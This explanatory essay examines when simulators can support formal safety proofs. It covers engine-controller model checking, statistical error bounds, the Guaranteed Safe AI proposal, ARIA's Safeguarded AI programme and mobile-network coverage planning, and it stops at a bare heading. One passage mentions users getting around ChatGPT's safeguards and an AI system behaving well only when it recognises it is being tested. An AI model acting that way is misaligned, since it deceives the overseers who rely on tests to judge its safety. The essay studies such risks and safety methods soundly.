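# When a simulator can be trusted as the basis for a safety proof: mobile networks and self-driving cars compared

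## What a safety proof about a simulated system shows

A simulator is a computer model that engineers run to predict how a real system would behave. Mobile operators use simulators to decide where to put antennas, and car makers use them to test driving software before it is used in traffic. Simulators also matter for mathematical proofs that software is safe. A proof has to be about something that is described exactly, and nobody can describe a city or an engine exactly, so the proof has to be about a model instead. For a complicated physical system, the most detailed model available is often the simulator that engineers already use.

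Formal verification means proving mathematically that a controller meets a specification, assuming its actions have the effects that a world model predicts. The controller is the software under test, which chooses the actions (driving researchers also call it a policy). The specification states precisely what counts as safe behaviour. A world model is any model that predicts the effects of the controller's actions, such as a simulator.

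If the simulator doesn't model ice, the theorem applies only to a world without ice. Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* that proofs about automated vehicles often rest on assumptions that engineers can only validate outside the proof. So we can apply the proof to real roads only if it is based on a trusted simulator, one whose results people accept as evidence about reality for a stated use and within stated limits.

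### Verification, validation and accreditation

Engineers use "verification" for two different jobs. Formal verification applies to the controller, while code verification checks that the simulator computes its own equations and rules correctly. A simulator can pass code verification and still represent the real system poorly, because its equations may be wrong.

Validation means checking a simulator's predictions against measurements of the real system. Under the official US definition, which the defence procurement site AcqNotes reproduces in *Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, validation establishes how accurately a model represents the world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the model". *Grounds for trust* (2019), a philosophical paper on why anyone should believe a computer simulation, cites a breakdown of validation into three tasks. Engineers compare the simulator's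 output with experimental measurements, interpolate or extrapolate from the measured conditions to those of the intended use, and judge whether the estimated accuracy is good enough for that use. Most of the room for dispute is in the extrapolation, because nobody measures every condition.

A simulator's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which somebody has measured its error and found it acceptable. *Assessing Excel VBA Suitability for Monte Carlo Simulation* (2015) quotes a textbook definition that requires satisfactory accuracy "over the domain of the model's intended applicability". If the intended use goes beyond the domain of validity, the measurements alone are not enough to support it.

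Whether a simulator is valid depends on what it is used for. *Simulator Semantics for System Level Formal Verification* (Mancini, Mari and colleagues, 2015) simulates a motor-driven pendulum balanced on its pivot. The pendulum's angular acceleration is (g/l) sin θ + u/(ml²), where θ is the angle from upright, l the length, m the mass, g gravity and u the motor's torque. This equation leaves out friction, which probably makes little difference when checking whether a given torque can catch the pendulum in the next half second. But the same simulator is wrong about how long the pendulum swings after the motor stops, because the simulated pendulum never comes to rest and every real one does.

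Accreditation is an authority's decision that a simulator is acceptable for a stated use. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2009) required that models and simulations supporting its decisions "shall be accredited for an intended use", and the instruction that replaced it (DoD, 2024) keeps the sequence of verification, validation and accreditation. Accreditors have no formula for this decision. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) defines credibility as the confidence a stakeholder places in a model for a specific purpose, based on independent evidence, and describes it as subjective. NASA's Standard 7009B tries to make the judgment more rigorous with recommendations on tracing data, verification, validation, technical review and process management, and engineers must revisit the requirements whenever they modify the model. Two competent reviewers could still disagree about whether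 the same validation data is sufficient.

### Proving things about the simulator's own equations

A proof can use a simulator in three ways. The most demanding is to treat the simulator's equations and rules as the formal model and reason about them without running the simulator.

In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) propose using a simulator to prove the safety of neural networks that interpret camera images. Nobody can define the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so nobody can state a theorem about it. A simulator avoids this problem because it draws each image from a description of the scene. Let s be such a description (how many pedestrians there are, where they stand, the weather), let g(s) be the image the simulator draws from it, and let f be the network. The statement to prove is that for every possible s, the output f(g(s)) is correct given s. "Correct"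 has a definite meaning here because s lists the pedestrians. A solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a logical formula, searches for an s that makes this statement false. If none exists, the network is right on every image the simulator could draw, including images it has never drawn.

Girard-Satabin and colleagues use a tiny demonstration. The "simulator" is a short script that puts one-pixel obstacles on a black-and-white grid, and the network must give the order to change direction if any obstacle lies in the bottom half. A nine-by-nine grid has 2^81 possible images, about 2.4 × 10^24, which is too many to test one by one, so the logical approach has a real advantage. But the paper announces the proof in its abstract and defers the experimental results to a later version, and it leaves a practical way of encoding a simulator to future work. Even with better solvers,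 the theorem would cover pedestrians only as the simulator draws them.

The equations in detailed physical models are usually the obstacle to a proof. Mancini, Melatti and Tronci (2023) write in *Optimising Highly-Parallel Simulation-Based Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* that industrial models tend to be systems of highly non-linear differential equations, too complex for symbolic reasoning. Simulink is a standard engineering tool for building such models. Nazaria (2018), in *Simulation Based Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a thesis from the same group in Rome, says that formal methods for Simulink work well on critical subsystems where time moves in discrete steps and variables take few values, but not on the complete system.

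### Running every scenario

The Rome group's own method needs no access to the equations. In *System level formal verification via model checking driven simulation*, Mancini, Mari and colleagues (2013) generated every scenario in a formally defined finite set and simulated each one. They tested the method on a fuel controller for a petrol engine, an example that comes with Simulink. The controller reads four sensors (throttle angle, engine speed, oxygen in the exhaust and air pressure in the manifold) and should keep working when one fails briefly.

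The 2015 paper explains why running a simulator can amount to a proof. The simulated system must be deterministic, so that the same starting state and inputs always give the same result. Anything uncertain, such as a sensor fault, is treated as an input, which the group calls a disturbance. The engineers list the possible disturbances, fix how long a scenario lasts, and fix the time step at which disturbances can occur, which leaves a finite number of sequences. They discard the sequences that cannot arise in operation and run the simulator on all the others, while a small program called a monitor checks the specification. The result is PASS if no sequence violates the specification. Otherwise it is FAIL, together with the sequence that caused the violation. If the monitor is correct, a PASS proves that the simulated system meets the specification under those disturbances up to the time limit,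 even though the engineers treat the simulator as a black box.

A finite set of scenarios can be very large. The fuel controller in the 2023 paper has 195,869,671 scenarios, which would take roughly 248 years to simulate on one processor at about 40 seconds each. Many scenarios begin identically, so the simulator can save its state where they diverge and reload it for each one. Mancini and colleagues found that this made the work up to eight times faster, and they planned campaigns for as many as 65,536 processor cores. They estimated the completion times from a sample of simulator commands because running all the campaigns would have taken too long. For an actual run, Nazaria cites an earlier experiment that took about 27 hours on 64 eight-core machines, compared with more than 200 days sequentially.

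An "exhaustive" check covers only the set of scenarios that the engineers defined. In the 2015 version of the fuel example, only the oxygen and pressure sensors can fail, at least a second passes between faults, and every fault clears within a second. A PASS therefore doesn't cover a throttle sensor that sticks or a fault that lasts a minute. Nazaria states that the guarantee assumes "all and only the relevant scenarios" are in the specification. The group generates the set from explicit rules rather than using a hand-made database. This helps because a reviewer can read a page of rules and notice that the throttle sensor never fails, but it cannot show that the rules are complete.

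### Sampling scenarios and bounding the error

When even the finite set is too big to simulate in full, engineers sample from it. *Scaling Up Statistical Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems via Algorithm Ensemble* (Picchiami, Parmentier and colleagues, 2024) states that exhaustive simulation over all plausible scenarios is rarely possible. The alternative is statistical model checking, in which engineers simulate the system for finitely many runs and use statistics to infer whether it meets the specification (Legay and Delahaye, 2010, *Statistical Model Checking*).

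Suppose the simulated system breaks its specification with some unknown probability p when scenarios come at random from a fixed distribution. The engineers make k independent runs and count the fraction that fail. Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of this fraction being off by d or more is at most 2·exp(−2kd²), whatever p is. To keep that chance below α, they need

k ≥ ln(2/α) / (2d²).

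For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and ln(40) is about 3.689. With d = 0.01 the denominator is 0.0002, so k must be at least 18,445. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) give the same figure in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*. They recommend a sharper method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee.

The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of scenarios. At 40 seconds a run, 18,445 runs of the fuel controller take about eight and a half days on one processor, while the full set of scenarios would take 248 years. But a tolerance of 0.01 is loose for a safety property, and reducing it to 0.001 takes about a hundred times as many runs, or 1,844,440. If all 18,445 runs succeed, Hoeffding's inequality only puts the failure probability below 1%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval puts it below about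 0.0002, or one in 5,000.

Even this statistical step can go wrong in practice. Budde and colleagues surveyed the tools and found that only two of the ten that let a user request a given precision used a method that always delivers the stated confidence. Many of the others rely on the bell-curve approximation, which fails when rare events matter. One test estimated an average that came almost entirely from a rare outcome. With 500 runs, the textbook 95% confidence interval contained the true value about 39% of the time.

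A sound method fixes that problem but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. The difference between the estimate and the real failure probability has two parts. Sampling error is the difference between the estimate and the simulator's true failure probability, and model error is the difference between the simulator's failure probability and the real one. The number of runs k appears only in the bound on sampling error.

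If the real engine stalls in 5% of fault scenarios and the simulated one in 2%, engineers will probably report a rate between 1% and 3% after 18,445 runs, and probably between 1.9% and 2.1% after 1.8 million. The extra runs make the estimate more precise, but it is still wrong about the real engine, and the narrower interval may well make people trust it more. The distribution of scenarios is also part of the model. If sensors really fail in clusters and the engineers sample faults evenly, the estimate will be off even if the simulated physics is perfect.

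### From the simulator to the real system

A safety proof about a slightly inaccurate simulator can still bound the probability that the real system is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes verifying AI systems against world models, gives a simple bound in a footnote. If the specification covers n time steps and the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, then a controller that provably meets the specification in the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1−e)^n.

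If the model and reality have agreed so far, they still agree after the next step with probability at least 1−e. They therefore agree throughout n steps with probability at least (1−e)^n, and in that case what holds in the model holds in reality.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the theorem behind this for systems that move at random between states with visible labels. They call two states approximately bisimilar if their labels match and, for any move one can make, the other can make a matching move with at most e less probability, ending again in a matching state. The probability of any property over n steps then differs between the two states by at most 1−(1−e)^n, which is never more than ne. Some systems reach this bound, as *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) confirms, so nobody can guarantee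 a smaller one without more information about the system.

With e = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, the guarantee is about 0.905. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds and 36,000 in an hour, by which point the guarantee has fallen below 3%. To get 0.999 over just 1,000 steps, e must be about one in a million. These figures are lower bounds. A real system may do far better, since many modelling errors do no harm, but the evidence for that has to come from outside the proof.

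The same bound also applies when the simulated failure probability is estimated by sampling. Suppose 18,445 simulated runs of 1,000 steps each all succeed, so the simulated failure probability is below 0.0002 at 95% confidence. With e = 0.0001, the real failure probability could still be as high as 0.0002 plus 0.095. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is about the simulator's accuracy, and more runs cannot reduce it.

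All of this assumes that e is known, which is a strong assumption. Finding e first requires a definition of being "wrong" at a step. A simulator of a physical system is slightly off at every step, so the useful definition counts a step as wrong only when the real state ends up too far from the simulated one for the next prediction to be good. The definition needs care because it is not enough to limit how far the transition probabilities differ. Bian and Abate show that under this simpler definition from the literature, the error in the probability of reaching some state can rise to 1 in two steps, however small e is.

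The bound also has to hold in every state the system can reach, given everything that has happened up to then, and not just on average. An engine model might be wrong once in 10,000 steps over a typical drive but once in ten during a cold start, so the average would understate the error rate for a controller starting a cold engine. The bound must hold for every action the controller might take, too. Bian and Abate note that their results extend to systems with a choice of actions if the condition covers all choices. An error rate measured with one controller may not hold for another, which may steer the system into states that the first one never visited.

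Checking a simulator against the real system also takes many measurements. To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 0.0001, engineers need about 30,000 independent comparisons with no errors. For a rate below one in a million, they need about three million. These comparisons bound only the average error rate over the sampled conditions. To bound the worst case, engineers also need an argument from physics, or they need to restrict the system to a domain of validity that they have tested densely. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to include its domain of applicability, with the relevant parts open to monitoring while the system runs.

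For most simulators nobody has a defensible value of e, so a figure like 0.905 would only be an illustration. The formula is probably more useful for calculating how accurate the simulator would have to be, given how long the system must stay safe and with what probability. Often that calculation is enough to show that the available validation data fall far short.

### False confidence and false alarms

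The bound treats every modelling error alike, but the direction of an error matters a great deal for safety. A simulator can give false confidence by showing a controller meeting its specification when the real system would violate it, or raise a false alarm by showing a violation that would not happen in reality. Schwammberger and colleagues warn that an inaccurate simulator may lead to false claims that a property holds, and conclude that engineers must check simulated behaviour against physical test data. The monitor can cause either problem even when the simulator is perfect. Nazaria points out that engineers usually write monitors by hand, and that a bug in one can produce a wrongful PASS or FAIL.

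A safety claim has to exclude false confidence. It can tolerate false alarms, although they can lead engineers to waste weeks on faults that do not exist or make a good controller worse to satisfy a bad simulator. False alarms are easy to find because a FAIL comes with a particular scenario, which engineers can reproduce on the real system where it is safe to do so. To discover that a PASS was wrong, they would have to find the bad scenario among all those that the simulator had cleared.

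This is a reason to build simulators that err towards pessimism. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for models that, where feasible, overestimate the range of things that could happen. For human behaviour, they suggest replacing a single prediction with a set of possible actions and proving safety for every action in the set. Engineers can also tighten the specification by the error they have measured, so that the simulated system must stay safe by at least that margin. A simulator so pessimistic that every controller fails in it would never produce false confidence, but it would be useless because no controller could be proved safe.

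A simulator can be pessimistic about one hazard and optimistic about another. If it overstates a car's stopping distance, it overstates the risk of hitting the vehicle in front but understates the risk of being hit from behind, because the simulated car slows down more gently than the real one and gives the driver behind more time to react.

A simulator's overall accuracy does not show whether its errors are false alarms or false confidence. If its verdict matches the physical test in 98 scenarios out of 100, its accuracy is 98% whichever kind of error the two mismatches are. But if both are false alarms, every scenario it passed was safe, whereas if both are false confidence, the real system failed in two of the scenarios it passed.

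## Guaranteed Safe AI: verifying AI systems against a world model

The Rome group's proofs concern narrow controllers, such as the one for the petrol engine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 paper with the error bound described above, proposes extending proofs of this kind to AI systems in general. Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call a system guaranteed safe if it has a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification in the world model.

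They argue against relying on tests alone because tests can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An AI system may also pass tests by recognizing when it is being tested and behaving well only then.

Without a world model, engineers can only prove things about an AI system's outputs, for instance that a steering command never exceeds 30 degrees. To prove that nobody gets hurt, they need a model of how the command affects the car and the people near it. The AI system itself can stay a black box, as long as the verifier can prove that the guarantee holds.

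Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for a person to check), and want at least 8 for a strong guarantee. A PASS from the Rome group's exhaustive method would probably count as 9, since it proves that the failure probability is zero relative to the simulator. Specifications also have a scale, whose top level is a complete statement of everything people might want. A car's specification can be much lower on that scale. Engineers can formally define a collision but not "an image that contains a pedestrian", so specifying the whole vehicle is often easier than specifying its parts.

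### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models, by how much safety each kind would provide if engineers managed to build it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the code. |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box. |
| 2 | A learned system that generates probabilistic causal models. People can test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed. |
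| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physics. |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

A probabilistic causal model sets out which quantities influence which others, and with what probabilities, so engineers can ask what would have happened if the controller had acted differently.

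A model is a sound abstraction if it allows for everything the real system can do. Whenever the real system takes a step, the result, described in the model's terms, must be among the outcomes the model allows from the same starting point. The frictionless pendulum fails this test because the model rules out coming to rest. If engineers let friction take any value between zero and a maximum that no real pendulum exceeds, the model becomes sound as far as friction is concerned.

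*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that not every level can support a guarantee, and every route it recommends leads to Level 2 or higher. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims for Levels 2 to 4. A Level 1 world model is a black box, so an auditor can examine only its outputs. That fits badly with the requirement in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that people be able to audit the world model or monitor it at run time. The learned driving simulators that some car developers now train are at Level 1.

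Engineered simulators are harder to place. Dalrymple and colleagues put hand-built models at Level 4 or 5, citing the models behind controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars. This seems too generous by their own definitions. Engineers usually fill a simulator with measured constants and fitted curves, which they justify by comparison with data, and hardly anyone has proved such a simulator to be a sound abstraction of physics. Level 3 is a better fit, provided that experts have audited the whole simulator. If a vendor keeps the code secret, an outside reviewer is not much better off than with a Level 1 model.

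The levels measure how much people can inspect or prove, not how accurate a model is. A black box trained on a great deal of data may predict traffic better than rules that an expert can read, and the authors accept that there may sometimes be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A model at a high level therefore still needs validation. One system can also mix levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a much weaker model of the people around it.

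### Overapproximation

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would amount to a human-level AI. They therefore prefer to use overapproximation, which means proving safety for a whole set of possible actions without assigning probabilities to them.

In a simple example, one car follows another, both travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The software in the rear car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², so the car travels 10 + 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 43.3 metres from the moment the front car starts to brake until it stops. An ordinary model of the driver in front would predict how hard that driver brakes. An overapproximation instead includes every braking rate from 0 to 8 m/s². At 8 m/s² the front car stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, and with gentler braking it travels further.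 A gap of more than 18.3 metres is therefore safe however the driver brakes within that range.

The proof now depends on the figure of 8. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops in five metres, its behaviour is outside the set and the theorem no longer applies. The engineers could enlarge the set to include this, which would reduce e in the (1−e)^n bound but require a gap of more than 38.3 metres. But a set that included everything physically possible would make driving impossible, because a pedestrian at the kerb could always step out. Engineers therefore have to leave some behaviour out, and each omission is an empirical claim about people that somebody should check against data.

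### Checking the model at run time

Engineers can also check the world model while the system is running. A monitor checks whether incoming observations are consistent with the model, and a backup takes over if they aren't. Dalrymple wants the monitor to track the quantities that the safety proof relies on. For the two cars, these would include how hard the front car brakes and how well the rear car's tyres grip.

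Switching the controller off would be dangerous in a moving car, so the backup must be able to bring the car to a safe state. For automated vehicles, Dalrymple and colleagues propose giving the backup a smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions. A proof about the backup should then still hold in some of the unexpected situations that invalidate the proof about the main controller.

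A monitor can only detect a mismatch once it shows up in the data. A car on an icy road that looks dry may get no evidence of ice until it brakes, and by then the backup has to operate on the same ice. The proof for the backup must therefore cover any conditions the monitor detects late. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest letting a system run only for a limited time before it needs fresh verification. This shortens the period each proof has to cover, but twenty runs of 50 steps are no safer than one run of 1,000 unless the checks in between catch errors in the model.

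Run-time monitoring is nevertheless the part of the proposal closest to practice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on formally verifying the plans of agents that run on large language models, finds that monitoring is the only approach with demonstrated production use. The guarantees cover one step or a short horizon. In one of the studies, agents that carry out transactions did not reliably complete the task safely even when most of the individually unsafe actions were blocked.

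### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that no engineered system today comes with a formal guarantee about its physical behaviour. He gives the example of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. According to an analysis he cites, software and programming failures make up only about a fifth of the risk on Mars missions.

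Dickson thinks sufficiently accurate models are furthest out of reach for the most serious threats, because those threats involve human bodies and minds. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need measured starting conditions, and a multi-year project to map human brain tissue covered about a millionth of a brain.

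How far this objection applies depends on what the proof has to show. Dalrymple and colleagues make two suggestions about DNA synthesis. One is a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a model of the machine and a way to recognise those pathogens, but no model of the human body. The other is an AI system that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below some bound. Here Dickson is right, because the world model would have to relate molecular structure to disease in general, and biologists cannot do that. The proof about the two cars needs only four numbers, not a brain scan. Dickson could fairly reply that these numbers are measurements, so the result is still an estimate about the real cars, but engineers can check the assumptions behind that estimate one at a time.

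Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, replies that known physics already describes everything in ordinary human experience, and that each engineering discipline has formal models supported by experiments. Knowing the laws helps less than this suggests, because Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect "immense computational complexity" in deriving models from basic physics, and because the laws do not supply the starting conditions. An engineer who uses Maxwell's equations to predict how a radio wave reflects off walls still has to find out where the walls are.

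Omohundro's better argument is that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This works well when the designer controls the surroundings as well as the machine, as in a computer chip or a fenced-off warehouse. On a public road, the approach works only for the car. Omohundro also cited a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which has come true. Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help with the proofs, but he thought the hard part was modelling and measurement, where better theorem provers make much less difference.

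Joar Skalse, who co-led the writing of the paper with Dalrymple, replies that a world model doesn't have to be entirely accurate, since proofs in cryptography and about aircraft controllers also rest on assumptions. He expects building one to be hard, but no harder than other approaches to AI safety, such as working out what happens inside a neural network.

The comparison with cryptography makes simulators look more trustworthy than they are. A cryptographic proof typically rests on a few published assumptions, such as that a certain mathematical problem is hard, and specialists spend years trying to break them. A detailed simulator may contain thousands of assumptions, most of which have had no such scrutiny. Aircraft controllers are a closer parallel, and their models are supported by decades of flight measurements.

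### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom the paper thanks for his feedback, makes a simpler complaint in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool that about a million programmers use. He says that if you prove safety relative to a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what might go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't.

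He is right that the problem moves to the world model, but it may be easier to solve there. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, so it is easier to check a model of the rules than to understand the program. They also expect developers to save money by reusing specifications and verification methods for each new AI system. With a simulator, that saving depends on whether the validation still holds for a new controller. Traffic is a much less favourable case than chess, because a good model of how people drive, walk and cycle may well be more complicated than the driving software.

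Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than anything verification tools can usefully handle. Run-time verification partly answers this, because a verifier can check each action a network proposes without analysing the network itself. The software for the rear car only needs to reject any action that would make the gap too small. Hatfield-Dodds still wants verification to be used, as one method among several and without exaggerated claims.

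People who write safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, already judge proofs partly on the point he raises. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the quality of formal verification as evidence depends on both whether the proof is sound and how well the verified model matches the implemented system.

### Does every safety method need a world model?

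Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. Their first reply is that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor. This accounts for uncertainty the modellers know about, but not for anything they forgot to model, such as ice.

They also argue that an AI system dangerous enough to worry about would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI system, where nobody can read it. A planner can also use a model too limited for a safety proof, because it can choose a plan that passes only through situations it predicts well. A safety proof has to hold in every situation the controller might reach.

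Their most general reply is that any method for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They conclude that if nobody can build a good enough world model for some specification, then presumably no other method can ensure that the system meets it.

The premise is correct, but the conclusion goes too far. Doctors can use a clinical trial to put an upper bound on how often a drug causes a side effect without modeling the whole body, as long as they assume that future patients resemble those in the trial. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar inference about a car that has driven a million miles without a test driver intervening, and warn that the inference could fail if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

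A simulation study of the same car would also need an assumption about other drivers, plus all the assumptions in the simulator's physics. But it could cover rare events and software that nobody has yet tried on a road. That is worth the extra assumptions only if the simulator is accurate in those untested conditions, and the paper says little about how to measure that accuracy.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

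ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to put such ideas into practice. Dalrymple published the first version of its thesis in February 2024. He wanted to use the most capable AI models to help build a "gatekeeper", an AI that works out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keeps it within agreed limits. By the end of the programme, the system demonstrated was meant to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain. He suggested "5G beamforming/subchannel allocation" as one possible domain, which means deciding where a mobile mast aims its signals and which slices of spectrum it uses. He also named electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

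Dalrymple's criteria for choosing a domain suit mobile networks. Scientists should understand the problem in principle and be able to measure it, and small differences in the starting conditions should not make predictions unreliable. Ideally, the main difficulty would be the number of components. The domain should also have an existing controller to compare with. A domain that meets these criteria is a good candidate for an accurate simulator, and most of the cases that Dickson considers hopeless do not meet them. Dalrymple also planned for the gap between simulation and reality. The machine-learning strand would demonstrate a verified controller in simulation, and the applications strand would aim for a production deployment.

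Nine teams received funding in the applications strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Later that year, Dalrymple stopped the selection of a team for the machine-learning strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from November, he explained that every leading AI model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought many of the capabilities he wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway.

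ARIA then dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, but allowed existing projects to run to their scheduled end. ARIA explained on its *Safeguarded AI* page that it had wanted to demonstrate a less risky way of deploying powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which ARIA said rapid progress had shown to be false.

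Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director by the end of April 2026, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). In *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, Ammann attributes the change of plan to faster AI progress and a lower chance of timely international consensus on gatekeepers. The £18 million for machine learning went to tools that help AI agents produce formal proofs, and cybersecurity became the first area of application. ARIA has since backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Applicants under the current rolling call must state their assumptions about attackers. A proof cannot test those assumptions, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page says that a separate team will stress-test each verified system.

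The change moves the programme to an area where Dickson's objection is weaker, but it is not a concession to him, because ARIA doesn't say that world models proved too hard to build. When engineers verify software, they can reason about the code that will actually run, and the remaining model error comes mostly from the hardware and from unanticipated attacks. Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence research programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence that verified software can resist hackers, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove how a helicopter will fly.

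The new thesis takes up several of the critics' points. Ammann writes that as proofs grow, trust concentrates in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which people must audit carefully. She also says that anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system in front of them. Dickson had raised the same problem about DNA synthesis machines, whose buyers could not easily tell whether the hardware matched the proof. For scientific models, such as those of climate and epidemics, Ammann suggests that it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness. Such a proof could show that the parts of a climate model agree with one another, but not that the model represents the climate accurately.

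Work on physical systems continues in the theory strand. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes the strand's goal as a language in which people can model many application domains and "soundly over approximate" them. Telecommunications also remains on Ammann's list of domains to attempt as the tools mature. She has not decided whether to open another call for applications in 2027, the year the programme ends.

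## Simulators used to plan mobile networks, and how they are validated

Dalrymple suggested mobile networks as one domain for a verified AI controller, and their operators already base spending decisions on simulations. A mast is expensive and hard to move, so before building one, an operator's engineers run a simulator, called a planning tool, that predicts where phones will get a usable signal.

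### How a planning tool predicts coverage

Planning tools work in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which an extra 10 dB means ten times the power and an extra 3 dB about twice the power. Engineers express absolute power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt.

The calculation starts at the mast. Suppose the transmitter puts out 46 dBm, about 40 watts, and the antenna adds 15 dB by concentrating the power towards the phone, which makes 61 dBm. The tool then subtracts the path loss, the amount by which the signal weakens on the way. Tarhouni, Al-Zubi and Alouini (2025), in *Machine Learning-based Path Loss Prediction in Suburban Environment*, give a common formula for it:

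PL(d) = PL(d₀) + 10·n·log₁₀(d/d₀) + X

Here d is the distance to the phone and d₀ is a reference distance of one metre. PL(d₀) is the loss over that metre in empty space, which is 38.5 dB at 2 GHz. The exponent n sets how quickly the signal fades. In empty space n is 2, so the signal loses 20 dB each time the distance grows tenfold. In a town n might be 3.5, so the signal would lose 35 dB over the same tenfold increase.

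X stands for shadowing, the effect of the particular buildings, hills and trees in the way. The formula does not describe these obstacles individually, so it treats X as a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. 3GPP, the consortium that writes the 4G and 5G standards, publishes values of σ for different surroundings in a report whose European edition is ETSI's *Study on channel model for frequencies from 0.5 to 100 GHz* (2026). The values range from 3 dB in an office with a clear line of sight to about 8 dB in a city street without one.

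Finally, the tool compares the received power with the receiver threshold, the weakest signal the phone can use. It repeats the calculation for every square on a map and marks the squares where the signal is strong enough.

### The margin at the edge of a cell

If the phone in the example needs at least −95 dBm, the signal can lose up to 156 dB. With n = 3.5, the average loss reaches that limit at about 2.3 km. But shadowing makes the loss worse than average in half of all places at that distance, so only half would have service.

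Planners therefore keep the average signal some margin, M decibels, above the threshold. The share of places with service is then Φ(M/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In a teaching exercise from the University of British Columbia, users at the edge of the cell have an average margin of 8 dB and σ is also 8 dB, so Φ(1), or about 84% of them, can place a call. To serve 80% of places with the same σ, M must be 0.84 × 8 ≈ 6.7 dB. This margin reduces the radius of the example cell from 2.3 km to about 1.5 km.

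If real losses are 5 dB higher than the tool predicts, the true margin is only 1.7 dB. The share of places with service at the cell edge is then Φ(1.7/8), or about 59%, instead of the 80% the operator promised. Over the whole cell, the average share falls less, from about 92% to 81%, because phones near the mast receive a stronger signal than they need.

An error in the other direction costs money. If the signal loses 35 dB per tenfold increase in distance, one decibel of unnecessary margin can mean about 14% more cells for the same area, according to *Differential Fade Margin and Handoff Gain of Wireless Cellular Networks* (2012). By the same arithmetic, an operator that had underestimated losses by 5 dB would need almost twice as many cells to get back to 80%.

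The answer also depends on where the phone is. In the ETSI model, being inside a car adds an average of 9 dB of loss, with a standard deviation of 5 dB. Combining that deviation with the 8 dB of shadowing gives a σ of about 9.4 dB and a margin of 7.9 dB, and the radius of the example cell shrinks to roughly 750 metres. A coverage map is therefore of little use unless it states whether the phone is assumed to be outdoors, in a car or indoors.

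### Formulas, terrain profiles and ray tracing

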